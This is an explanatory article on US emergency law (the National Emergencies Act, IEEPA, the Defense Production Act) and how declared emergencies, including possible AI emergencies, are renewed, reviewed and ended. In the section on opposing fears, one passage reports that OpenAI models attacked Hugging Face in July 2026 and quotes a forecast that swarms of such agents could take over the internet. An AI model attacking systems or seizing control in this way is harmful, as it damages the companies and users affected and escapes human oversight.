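# Sunset, Review and Termination of Declared AI Emergencies

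## Emergency declarations and where AI stands

An emergency declaration is an official's formal statement that an emergency exists, and it makes available powers that officials otherwise cannot use. Many countries provide for such declarations in a constitution or a statute. In the United States, a governor can declare an emergency after a flood, the health secretary can declare one over a disease, and the president can declare one for the whole nation. The declaration by itself does not order anyone to do anything. The powers are in other laws, many of them decades old, and officials may use them only while a declaration is in force.

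The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 is the main statute governing how presidents declare, renew and end national emergencies. The president signs a proclamation or an executive order that describes the emergency and names the statutes the government will use, then issues orders under those statutes. Presidents often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets them block foreign transactions and assets. Such declarations are fairly routine. President Trump signed one on 26 August 2026 over the bulk-power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines that supplies the country, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

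Ending an emergency is usually harder for the law to handle than starting one. Legislatures give emergency powers to a single official because they expect to be too slow themselves, and the same official then usually decides whether the powers continue. That official knows most about the danger and will be blamed if it returns after the powers have ended, but risks little by keeping them. Even an honest and careful official would often renew the powers, so choosing better officials doesn't solve the problem. The law therefore needs separate rules for ending an emergency, which set in advance who decides, by what date, and what happens if nobody does.

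### Five ways an emergency can end

The simplest way for an emergency to end is by lapse, when its set time runs out without anyone acting. An official or a legislature can also decline to renew it. The legislature can vote to end it early, which in the US Congress takes a joint resolution that both houses must pass and the president can veto. A court can rule that the declaration, or something an official did under it, was unlawful. Finally, events can meet exit criteria, which are conditions set in advance to show that the emergency is over or that a restriction should be lifted.

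The official who declared the emergency can also end it early, which raises little concern. The rules matter when the official wants to continue it.

In practice the five overlap. Lapse and refusal to renew can look the same from outside because the powers end on a set date in both cases, but only a refusal shows that somebody considered whether to extend them. Exit criteria rarely work alone, because somebody has to certify that they have been met. A court ruling often removes a measure but leaves the declaration behind it in place.

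### Declarations, orders and standing powers

Talk of an "AI emergency" tends to run together three legal instruments that start and end differently.

A nationwide declaration covers a situation and names no company. It can make many powers available at once, and it stays in force until one of the endings above takes effect.

An emergency order is narrower than an emergency declaration. It is a binding command issued under an emergency power, for example one requiring an AI developer to keep a particular model off the market or disconnect it from the internet. The official who issued the order can rescind (withdraw) all or part of it, so an order can end while the declaration it rests on continues for years. A legislature could also allow such orders without a nationwide declaration.

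A standing power is part of ordinary law. An official can use it at any time without an emergency declaration, against one company or a whole industry.

The US government has already acted against one AI developer, Claude maker Anthropic, without declaring an AI emergency. The Commerce Department temporarily put export restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, as Ma reported in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (2026), and the Defense Department tried to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk, a label that a judge later ruled illegal. An export restriction may feel to the company much like an emergency order, but it is legally different. Export controls normally rest on a permanent 2018 statute, so the rules that require a president to renew a national emergency every year don't apply to them.

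The standing power most often raised in connection with AI is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act's powers of compulsion are in Title I. One of them puts the government's orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, and military buyers use it regularly. Under the broader powers, the president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. It has made little use of these broader powers since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

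Title VII is milder and lets the government collect information. President Biden used it in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs, their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

A standing power can come into play quickly. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted those limits removed. Rozenshtein thought the legal answer would depend on exactly what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model on different contract terms, the act's sweeping language on allocation arguably favoured the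 government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without the safeguards, that looked much more like a demand for a new product, and the act doesn't clearly let a president force a company to make something it does not make. No emergency declaration preceded the threat, so no time limit applied to it.

All of this concerns making a company supply something. In an AI emergency, the government would more probably want a company to stop, and it is not clear that a statute written for steel mills and tank factories allows it to order that. The government would have to rely mostly on the allocation power, with its language about conditions. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), experts warned in September that nobody had tested such Cold War-era tools against frontier models, the most capable AI models.

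The act has an expiry date, which Congress has moved many times, but the president's day-to-day authority depends on how the act defines "national defense". The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, quotes the statutory definition, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and "any directly related activity". Because the definition is so wide, a president seldom has to show that anything unusual is happening.

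### The position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no president had declared a national emergency over the dangers of AI systems. In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, but he was responding to China's access to the technology.

On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". The speech made headlines, but no vote followed. As Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, it changed no law, because under the NEA only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders wants Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. The bill had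 not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

The speech is better read as advance notice of legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in January, when they take the majority, according to Gioino. He argued for it as a precaution, conceding that the experts' fears might be misplaced but saying that he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

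President Trump, who does have the power, had taken the opposite line in September in response to Amodei's call for slower AI development, which other heads of AI companies backed within days. On 13 September Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" in a post quoted in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. In the same post he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Phillips identified the existing powers Trump had in mind as the DPA and national security laws. On 19 September Trump added the criminal and civil justice system, and announced an "AI Force" to watch for bad behaviour.

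Trump's claim is partly right. The export restrictions on Anthropic show that the government can act against one developer without new legislation. The claim is weaker on how such actions end, which he didn't address. Criminal law punishes conduct after the fact, and an export restriction covers foreign customers but leaves most domestic use alone. Neither includes a rule for deciding when a dangerous model has become safe enough to use again. The DPA was due to expire in December unless Congress extended it.

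Trump's other steps on AI have not amounted to an emergency declaration either. An order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists that order alongside others on a national policy framework for AI and on cures for childhood cancer, and none of these declares an emergency. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September he signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. That order changes terminology but activates no emergency powers. Trump had declared an emergency over the power grid only a month earlier, so his restraint on AI probably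 comes more from his view of the industry than from reluctance to use emergency powers.

Congress has not filled the gap. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. Two bills from this year, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would create powers written for AI, but they would need either his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

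### Two opposite fears

Critics fear that emergency powers will outlive the danger, and their usual example is the DPA. Congress passed it to mobilise industry for the Korean War, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that it has since become a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such intervention, but even readers who don't share that view can see that the act has lasted three-quarters of a century longer than the war.

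On this account, powers can do harm even when nobody uses them. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker, who observed that merely having an authority is sometimes enough leverage to get a result. A president with a lasting power to switch off a company's main product would hardly need to issue an order. A phone call might do, and it would leave nothing on paper for a court or legislature to review.

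The other fear is that the powers will lapse while the danger continues. AI differs here from the disasters most emergency laws were written for. A flood recedes whether or not the governor's declaration is still in force, but a model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can put the same model back into service, with the same faults, the morning after an order lapses. The danger may also be growing in the meantime. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of such agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, as Boak reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Amodei heads a company with its own interests, and his forecast may be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, a recess or an unrelated quarrel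 in Congress could let the powers lapse while they were still needed.

People who fear permanent emergency powers and people who fear the AI model may agree on every fact about the technology but want different rules for what happens when the legislature doesn't act. The first group will want the emergency to end unless the legislature votes to continue it, and the second will want it to continue unless the legislature votes to end it. If the legislature is deadlocked, which is a fair description of Congress on AI in 2026, the default rule determines whether the emergency ends.

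The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to what it calls the Trump administration's de facto licensing of AI models and does not want any president to have sole control over the industry. It still wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, within clear limits. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how such a restriction should end. If the executive branch can extend it indefinitely, it isn't temporary in any useful sense, but a fixed expiry date may come too early or too late.

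## How US national emergencies are renewed for decades

In the early 1970s Charles Mathias, a Republican senator, discovered that the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, was still in force. The government was using it to fight the war in Vietnam. The Senate set up a special committee with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. According to *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Thallam 2024), the committee was only meant to assess what would happen if the Truman emergency ended.

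The committee found four emergencies still in force, all of them out of date. President Roosevelt had declared the oldest in 1933, during the banking crisis. President Truman had declared another, and President Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The committee also counted 470 provisions of law that gave the president emergency powers, including powers to seize property, control transport and communications, and impose martial law. It observed that most Americans then alive had spent their whole lives under emergency rule. No president or Congress seems to have chosen this. The emergencies continued because the declarations had no end date and no one was responsible for ending them.

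Congress passed the NEA in 1976 to stop this happening again. Thallam, a former Senate aide who worked on reform of the act, compares the emergency powers to tools in a vault that the president could previously open at will. The act locked the vault, gave the president a key and put a timer on the lock. Each declaration would expire after one year unless the president renewed it. The president also had to publish each declaration and report every six months on what the emergency was costing. Congress could still end an emergency by its own vote, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 the president has been able to veto that vote, which leaves the one-year expiry as the main safeguard.

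The act does not define a national emergency. An early draft did, in terms that one committee report took to mean a "grave national crisis", but the Senate committee handling the bill thought even that wording too broad and cut it. Its members expected the statutes that grant the powers to set the conditions for using them. Most of those statutes set none, as Goitein told the Senate in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024). Without a legal test for whether an emergency exists, nobody can use the law to show that one is over. This makes emergencies hard to end, though critics usually complain that the lack of a test makes them too easy to declare.

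### How a renewal works

A national emergency ends on the anniversary of its declaration unless, during the 90 days before that date, the president sends Congress a notice that the emergency will continue and publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Each renewal lasts until the next anniversary, and the president can renew an emergency any number of times.

The energy emergency shows the sequence. Trump declared it on 20 January 2025, so the window for renewing it opened in late October. He signed the renewal notice on 12 January 2026 and the government published it two days later, so the emergency continued past its first anniversary. In the notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump argued that earlier policies had held back domestic energy supply and that the circumstances still posed an "unusual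 and extraordinary threat".

He did not have to give any grounds, because the NEA doesn't require the president to find that the danger persists or to produce evidence. Congress does not have to vote either. The emergency "will automatically terminate after one year unless the president publishes a notice", according to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a review by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). To declare an emergency under IEEPA, the president has to identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The NEA does not require the president to repeat that finding at renewal, though many notices include it.

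The act counts the 90-day renewal window back from the anniversary of the declaration, not forward from the last notice. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, the fullest public record of emergencies, is kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. It states that an Iran emergency declared on 15 March 1995 "technically lapsed for two months in 2018", because one renewal notice came on 13 January 2017 and the next on 12 March 2018. Both notices fell within the 90 days before an anniversary, so on the better reading the emergency never lapsed.

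Some emergencies do lapse. The Brennan Center found no sign that anyone renewed or ended the swine flu emergency that President Obama declared in October 2009, or the critical minerals emergency that President Trump declared in September 2020. Both expired automatically, as Congress intended, but this happens when a president has no further use for the powers, which is also when automatic expiry is least needed.

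### The Iran emergency, 1979 to 2026

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter declared a national emergency, the first under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), and blocked Iranian government property under US jurisdiction. The hostages came home in January 1981, after the two governments reached agreements dated 19 January that also dealt with frozen assets and set up a tribunal for claims between the two countries.

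The emergency is still in force. Trump signed the latest renewal notice on 3 November 2026, extending it past its 47th anniversary. Eight presidents, starting with Carter, have renewed it 47 times, once for every year since 1980.

The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the renewal in one sentence, which says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of 1981. President Biden gave the same reason in the same words in 2024, in a notice reproduced by Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes. Trump used them again in the notice printed in the Federal Register (2025). The phrase understates conditions in November 2026, when Iranians were living with electricity cuts and a record-low currency under an American military blockade, according to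 PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026). The dates change each autumn, but the text gives no hint that anyone has reconsidered the emergency.

Less depends on the 1979 declaration than its fame suggests. It supports Carter's blocking order and the measures that go with it, so ending the emergency would remove the legal basis for freezing property still held under that order. The oil, trade and financial sanctions that most people associate with Iran rest on a separate emergency declared in March 1995. Presidents have built on that emergency repeatedly, most recently in February 2026, and they renew it every March. The White House (2026) distinguished the two emergencies in this year's notice, linking the older one to the hostage crisis. A president could let the 1979 emergency lapse and keep the main sanctions on Iran, but would gain very little by doing so,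 and opponents would call it a favour to Tehran.

Carter also declared a third Iran emergency, in April 1980. He lifted its prohibitions in January 1981 but left the emergency in place, and the Brennan Center could find no record that any president renewed or ended it. Under the NEA, it should have lapsed in April 1981.

### How many are in force

By 24 June 2026, presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the NEA by the Brennan Center's count, and about 48 were still in force. The exact number depends on whether one counts a few recent entries that show no renewal. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a March newsletter article in The Preamble, gave the same figure. In May 2024 there were 43, according to testimony in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024). The June figure does not include the bulk-power emergency of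 August 2026.

The Brennan Center's list runs by date. Sorted by purpose, the emergencies in force in June come out roughly like this:

| Purpose | Number | Examples, with year declared |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and other measures aimed at one country, government or conflict | 28 | Iran (1979), North Korea (2008), Russia (2021) |
| Threats that cross borders, such as terrorism, drugs and hacking | 11 | Weapons of mass destruction (1994), cyberattacks (2015) |
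| Trade, technology and investment | 4 | Export controls (2001), investment in Chinese technology (2023) |
| Military forces, shipping, the border and energy | 5 | The 11 September attacks (2001), energy (2025) |

Some of these groupings are debatable, but most of the listed emergencies are clearly a means of putting economic pressure on foreigners. Twelve of the emergencies had been in force for more than twenty years.

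A little under half of all declarations have ended, many because a president chose to end them. President George H. W. Bush revoked the emergency over apartheid South Africa in 1991, and Biden ended the one over Zimbabwe in 2024. Emergencies are more likely to end after a change of president. Trump renewed his first border-wall emergency on 15 January 2021, and Biden terminated it five days later. Biden renewed an emergency over the West Bank on 14 January 2025, and Trump ended it within a week. The annual expiry date played no part in these decisions. Each new president ended the emergency because he disagreed with the policy behind it.

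### The energy and bulk-power emergencies

Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rely on IEEPA. All five responded to sudden events, such as Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September. In her account, that restraint broke down in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to get money for the border wall. The energy emergency of January 2025 is of the newer kind, because it does not rely on IEEPA and it concerns problems that had built up over years, a shortage of energy and an unreliable grid.

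Trump renewed the energy emergency for a year in January 2026, in a notice that named no condition for ending it, such as an energy price or a level of spare generating capacity. It will lapse on 20 January 2027 unless he renews it again, which he can already do. The Brennan Center lists later actions that build on the emergency, including orders on mineral production, the electricity grid and coal power, and five determinations under the DPA in April 2026. Each of these gives the administration another reason to renew it.

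The bulk-power emergency of 26 August 2026 does rest on IEEPA. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) restricts foreign-made equipment for the grid. The energy secretary can block a purchase from a supplier tied to certain foreign governments if it poses an undue risk, such as sabotage, and can have installed equipment disconnected or removed. Trump cited the growth of data centres and AI among the reasons the country depends more on electricity than it used to.

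The order gives the energy secretary 120 days to issue any rules it needs and 180 days to recommend changes to government purchasing. It sets no end date for the emergency and does not describe how secure the grid must be for the emergency to end. It does require the secretary to send Congress "recurring and final reports", which implies that the emergency could end. By law it lapses on 26 August 2027 unless Trump renews it. But the danger he describes, that foreign suppliers might hide back doors in transformers and control systems, will exist as long as the US buys this equipment from abroad, so it is hard to imagine an official reporting that the danger has passed.

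This is Trump's second emergency over the same equipment, after one he declared in May 2020. Biden suspended the first order for 90 days in January 2021, and the Brennan Center found no formal renewal or termination, so that emergency appears to have lapsed in May 2021. Trump argues in the new order that the threat has become more acute since his first term, which may be right. Still, the country went about five years without the emergency, and a lapse doesn't prevent a president from declaring the same emergency again.

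### Why presidents renew

Presidents renew emergencies mainly because measures they want to keep depend on the declaration. A president who has frozen a foreign government's money under IEEPA can generally keep it frozen only while the emergency lasts. Ending the emergency releases the money, which gives up leverage and signals to the other government that the pressure has ended. Renewing it takes only a page of text, which few people read.

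The emergency over Iraq has lasted since May 2003, when President George W. Bush declared it to protect an Iraqi development fund and related property. Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Part of the reason is in the renewal notice (Federal Register, 2026), which lists further orders, issued from 2003 to 2014, that have to continue along with the declaration. A president who wanted to end the emergency would first have to go through those orders and decide which to give up, which is more work than signing another renewal notice.

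Officials have been fairly open about treating the declaration as a formality. IEEPA required Obama to declare an emergency before he could impose sanctions over Venezuela in 2015, so he declared one, finding that the situation there was an unusual and extraordinary threat to the United States. Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reacted angrily, and Goitein recounts in her Senate testimony that the deputy national security adviser, Ben Rhodes, then told reporters that the United States did not believe Venezuela threatened its security. "We, frankly, just have a framework for how we formalize these executive orders," Rhodes said. That emergency is also still in force.

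A president who used an emergency declaration to keep a dangerous AI model offline would be in much the same position, since ending the declaration would release the model. One large difference is that sanctions fall mainly on foreigners, who have no vote and little influence in Washington, while an American AI company has customers, investors and lobbyists who would all press for an end to the declaration. Goitein found that, outside IEEPA, presidents have mostly revoked their declarations or let them expire once the threat had passed, which suggests that this difference could matter.

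### Should lasting sanctions rest on emergencies?

Long-running sanctions emergencies can be defended on reasonable grounds. Sanctions work by convincing a government that the pressure will last until it changes course, and a government that expects them to expire next spring can wait them out. Banks and shipping companies also need to know that a rule in force in June will still be in force in December. An accidental lapse could be impossible to undo, because frozen money can leave the country within hours. Congress seems to have accepted much of this reasoning. It has gone along with the practice for decades, and Goitein, a critic of the practice, concedes that Congress has arguably ratified the use of IEEPA in place of ordinary sanctions laws.

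The usual reply is that this is an argument for permanent sanctions, not permanent emergencies. Goitein discusses two emergencies that don't rely on IEEPA, one from 1996 over ships and Cuba and one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. She says a real crisis can change the world permanently and the government may then need permanent new powers, but Congress should grant them by changing the law. The same reasoning applies to a sanctions programme that has run for thirty years, because Congress has had ample time to decide whether it wants one.

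The reply is strong in principle, but it would be demanding for Congress to write and maintain laws for several dozen programmes. Export controls show how that can go wrong. When the export-control statute lapsed in 1983, President Reagan used IEEPA to keep its rules in force, and presidents did the same whenever Congress let the statute lapse again. The latest of these emergencies dates from August 2001. Trump renewed it in August 2025, even though export controls have had a permanent statute since 2018. Partly for this reason, the Brennan Center treats sanctions as a special case. It wants Congress to approve them, but would let members vote on the programmes as a package.

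Presidents also use old emergencies as a ready source of powers for new problems, which the need for continuity does not justify. President George W. Bush relied on the 11 September declaration to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, and in 2017 Trump used it to help fill a shortage of Air Force pilots. AI policy has already drawn on the emergency Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The Brennan Center lists Biden's October 2023 AI order, since rescinded, among the orders that later amended it. Trump renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026, so a future president could add AI measures to it without declaring a new one.

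## Why votes in Congress rarely end an emergency

In the NEA of 1976, Congress gave itself the power to end any emergency by a vote that the president could not veto, and required both houses to consider such a vote every six months. The Supreme Court made the veto-proof vote unusable in 1983, and Congress has mostly neglected the six-month requirement.

### The check designed in 1976

Under the original act, an emergency ended as soon as both houses passed a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. The drafters knew that opponents could keep such a resolution from reaching a vote. A committee chair can hold it back, and a Senate minority can filibuster, prolonging debate so that no vote takes place. The drafters therefore copied a fast-track procedure from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a law on the use of military force. That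 procedure let any member of either house bring a resolution to the floor, as the Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* explains.

The act still contains the fast track, and the Congressional Research Service's guide *National Emergencies Act* (2025) sets out the steps. A resolution goes first to a committee, which has 15 calendar days to report on it. If a Senate committee misses that deadline, the resolution is automatically taken from the committee. In the House, any member can move to take it from the committee, and the House debates that motion for 20 minutes and decides it by majority vote. The full chamber then has three calendar days to vote on the resolution. The other house follows the same steps, so a resolution can pass Congress in about 36 days even if both houses use all the time allowed, provided they agree on the text.

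These deadlines are weak. The act specifies no consequence if a house misses one, and because the Constitution lets each house make its own rules, either can vote to set the timetable aside.

### What INS v. Chadha changed

An immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), undid this design. A statute let either house of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to let a foreigner stay in the country, and the House used it against Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya whose visa had run out. The Supreme Court held that the House had in effect made law, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. A resolution under the NEA passed through both houses but bypassed the president, so it was unconstitutional too.

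In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the special committee of the 1970s, sponsored the change. He argued that a matter as grave as a national emergency should go through the full lawmaking process, and that the switch made little practical difference. If majorities in both houses wanted an emergency to end and the president disagreed, he said, either kind of resolution would lead to an impasse. Congress would then need a two-thirds override, its power over spending or some other constitutional remedy.

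Mathias was right about the position after *Chadha*, when a concurrent resolution no longer had legal force. But Congress had given up a great deal compared with the 1976 act, under which such a resolution would have ended the emergency without an impasse.

Congress can still express its view without the president's signature, but a recent example suggests that this achieves little. In June 2026 the Senate voted 50–48 for a war powers resolution on Iran that the House had already passed. The measure was symbolic, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), and the White House said it had "no significance".

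### How few members can keep an emergency alive

Since 1985, Congress has been able to end an emergency against the president's will only by overriding a veto. That takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

If the president wants to keep an emergency in force, 34 senators or 146 representatives, just over a third of either chamber, are enough to keep it. An emergency could therefore continue even if 66 senators and all 435 representatives voted to end it. Under the 1976 rule, 51 senators and 218 representatives could have ended it.

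Even a two-thirds majority on the first vote may not hold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* reports that in January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two domestic bills that had passed by veto-proof margins, because many Republicans changed sides. Voting to defeat their own president can hurt members far more politically than voting for the original bill.

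### The six-month review

Under the act, within six months of a declaration and in every six-month period after that, "each House of Congress shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Romano Mazzoli, a Kentucky Democrat, told the House in 1975 that members were deliberately forcing themselves to face the problem at regular intervals. But the wording is looser than he suggested, because a house that has to "consider a vote" doesn't clearly have to hold one. In practice, both houses have treated the clause as optional.

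Congress has seldom reviewed declared emergencies. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met in two consecutive six-month periods to review the Iran emergency, and each time it wrote to President Carter that no resolution to end the emergency was warranted. Its chairman, Frank Church, had co-chaired the Senate's special committee on national emergencies with Charles Mathias. After that, the Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or any committee discussing the end of an emergency until October 2005. The Iran emergency has now been through 94 six-month periods.

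Votes in Congress rarely end an emergency partly because there are so many emergencies to review. About 48 are in force, so under a literal reading of the law each house would consider 96 votes a year, most of them on sanctions that hardly any member wants to lift.

The House did vote in July 2023 on ending five of those sanctions emergencies, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. No resolution got more than 30 votes, and each had at least 381 against it. Regular reviews would therefore probably have changed very little for long-running sanctions. Neglecting those reviews matters more for emergencies over disputed domestic policy, where a vote might be close.

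Between 1976 and February 2025, members of Congress introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. Only one became law, the COVID-19 resolution that President Biden signed in 2023. The one practical effect of the six-month clause is that the Senate appears to allow one fast-track vote on each emergency in each six-month period, so a determined senator can keep bringing the same emergency back to a vote.

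### The votes since 2019

Members have forced or held votes much more often since Trump declared the border emergency in February 2019. These are the main ones on the border, energy and Canadian tariffs:

| Date | Emergency | Vote to end it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2019 | Southern border | House, 245–182 | Went to the Senate |
| 14 March 2019 | Southern border | Senate, 59–41 | Trump vetoed it the next day |
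| 26 March 2019 | Southern border (override) | House, 248–181 | 38 votes short |
| 25 September 2019 | Southern border | Senate, 54–41 | Went to the House |
| 27 September 2019 | Southern border | House, 236–174 | Trump vetoed it on 15 October |
| 17 October 2019 | Southern border (override) | Senate, 53–36 | 7 votes short |
| February 2025 | Energy | Senate, 47–52 | Failed |
| 2 April 2025 | Canadian tariffs | Senate, 51–48 | House did not vote on it |
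| 8 October 2025 | Energy | Senate, 47–51 | Failed |
| 29 October 2025 | Canadian tariffs | Senate, 50–46 | House did not vote on it |
| 11 February 2026 | Canadian tariffs | House, 219–211 | Went to a Senate committee |

The border votes show most clearly what Congress lost in *Chadha*. A Democratic House and a Republican Senate both voted to end the emergency, and under the 1976 rule it would have ended on 14 March 2019, 27 days after Trump declared it. Instead it lasted almost two more years, until Biden ended it. Twelve Republican senators voted for the resolution. At the 2024 hearing where Goitein testified, one of them, Rand Paul of Kentucky, called Trump's use of the power an abuse.

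The resolutions to end the energy emergency failed in the Senate, so no veto was needed. Senators Tim Kaine of Virginia and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, both Democrats, forced votes in February and October 2025. No Republican supported either resolution, according to Brugger (2025), in *Dems decry 'sham' energy emergency but fail to kill it*, and The Hill's *Senate defeats Democratic resolution to end Trump's energy emergency*. Such resolutions need only a simple majority, but they cannot get one when the president's party controls the chamber and stays united.

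Republicans did split over tariffs. Four of them, Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, voted with the Democrats in April and again in October to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The day before the October vote, the Senate also voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Brazil, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina supported that measure too, according to Deseret News' *Senate votes to undo Canada tariffs* (2025).

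By February 2026 both houses had voted to end the emergency over Canada, but no resolution had reached Trump. The Senate's resolution had been at the House's desk since 31 October, according to The Lobby News' *S.J.Res. 77* (2025). The House could have passed it unchanged and sent it to the president, but it passed a version sponsored by Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, instead. That version had to start again in the Senate Finance Committee. By June, Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2025) listed no further action on it, and the Supreme Court had already ruled against the tariffs.

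### How the House stopped the clock

The House took so long to vote because its Republican leaders had found a way to disable the fast track. Members can force a vote once a committee has held a resolution for 15 calendar days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the days left in that year's session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of the NEA, so the 15 days could not run out. It passed a similar rule in April to protect the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs, and acted again in September, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026). Opponents could then get a vote only through a special rule, which the leadership controls, or a discharge petition, which needs signatures from a majority of the House, according to Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025).

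House leaders put these provisions into the procedural rules that bring unrelated bills to the floor. A Republican who wanted a vote on tariffs therefore had to vote against the rule, which the party treated as a test of loyalty, even though the rule might cover bills the member supported. Hardly any did so for most of a year. During that time the tariffs stayed in place, and the Senate's resolutions could not get a House vote.

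After the block expired at the end of January 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it to 31 July. The Supreme Court was about to rule on the tariffs, and waiting would have spared Republicans an awkward vote. On 10 February the House defeated the rule containing the extension by 217 to 214, when Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley joined the Democrats. Massie complained that the resolution "literally says a day is not a day", and Kiley said that party leaders should not use such rules to "smuggle in unrelated provisions", according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The House passed the Meeks resolution the next day.

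The tactic is older than this wording, and both parties have used it. In 2019 House Democrats held their own vote on the border emergency and switched off the fast track for any further resolution on it. In June 2021 the Democratic majority did the same to a resolution by Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, to end the COVID-19 emergency. After he introduced an identical one two days later, the majority switched off the fast track for every resolution on that emergency.

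A statutory fast track can therefore protect members from a hostile committee, but not from a hostile House majority, which is most likely when the president's party controls the chamber. The Senate majority has so far let the votes go ahead, which is why most of the forced votes of 2025 took place there.

### What a losing vote is worth

The procedure has never overcome a veto, and its recent users didn't expect it to. Senator Tim Kaine said he forced the April 2025 vote to put every senator on record, according to his office's *Senate passes Kaine's effort to halt tariffs on Canada*. In October he predicted that each vote would make it harder for Republicans to stay silent. "It will become untenable for them to just close their eyes," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Senate votes 50-46 to nullify Trump tariffs on Canada* (2025).

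The Senate tallies so far don't support his view. The same four Republicans voted to end the Canada emergency both times, and support for ending the energy emergency stayed at 47 votes. If repeated votes do wear down a president's allies, the effect did not appear within six or eight months.

House leaders' efforts to avoid a vote, however, show that they thought it would hurt. They changed how days were counted several times, and then publicly lost a procedural rule, the seventh Johnson had lost as speaker, according to the Washington Examiner's *House fails to extend ban on Trump tariff repeal votes*.

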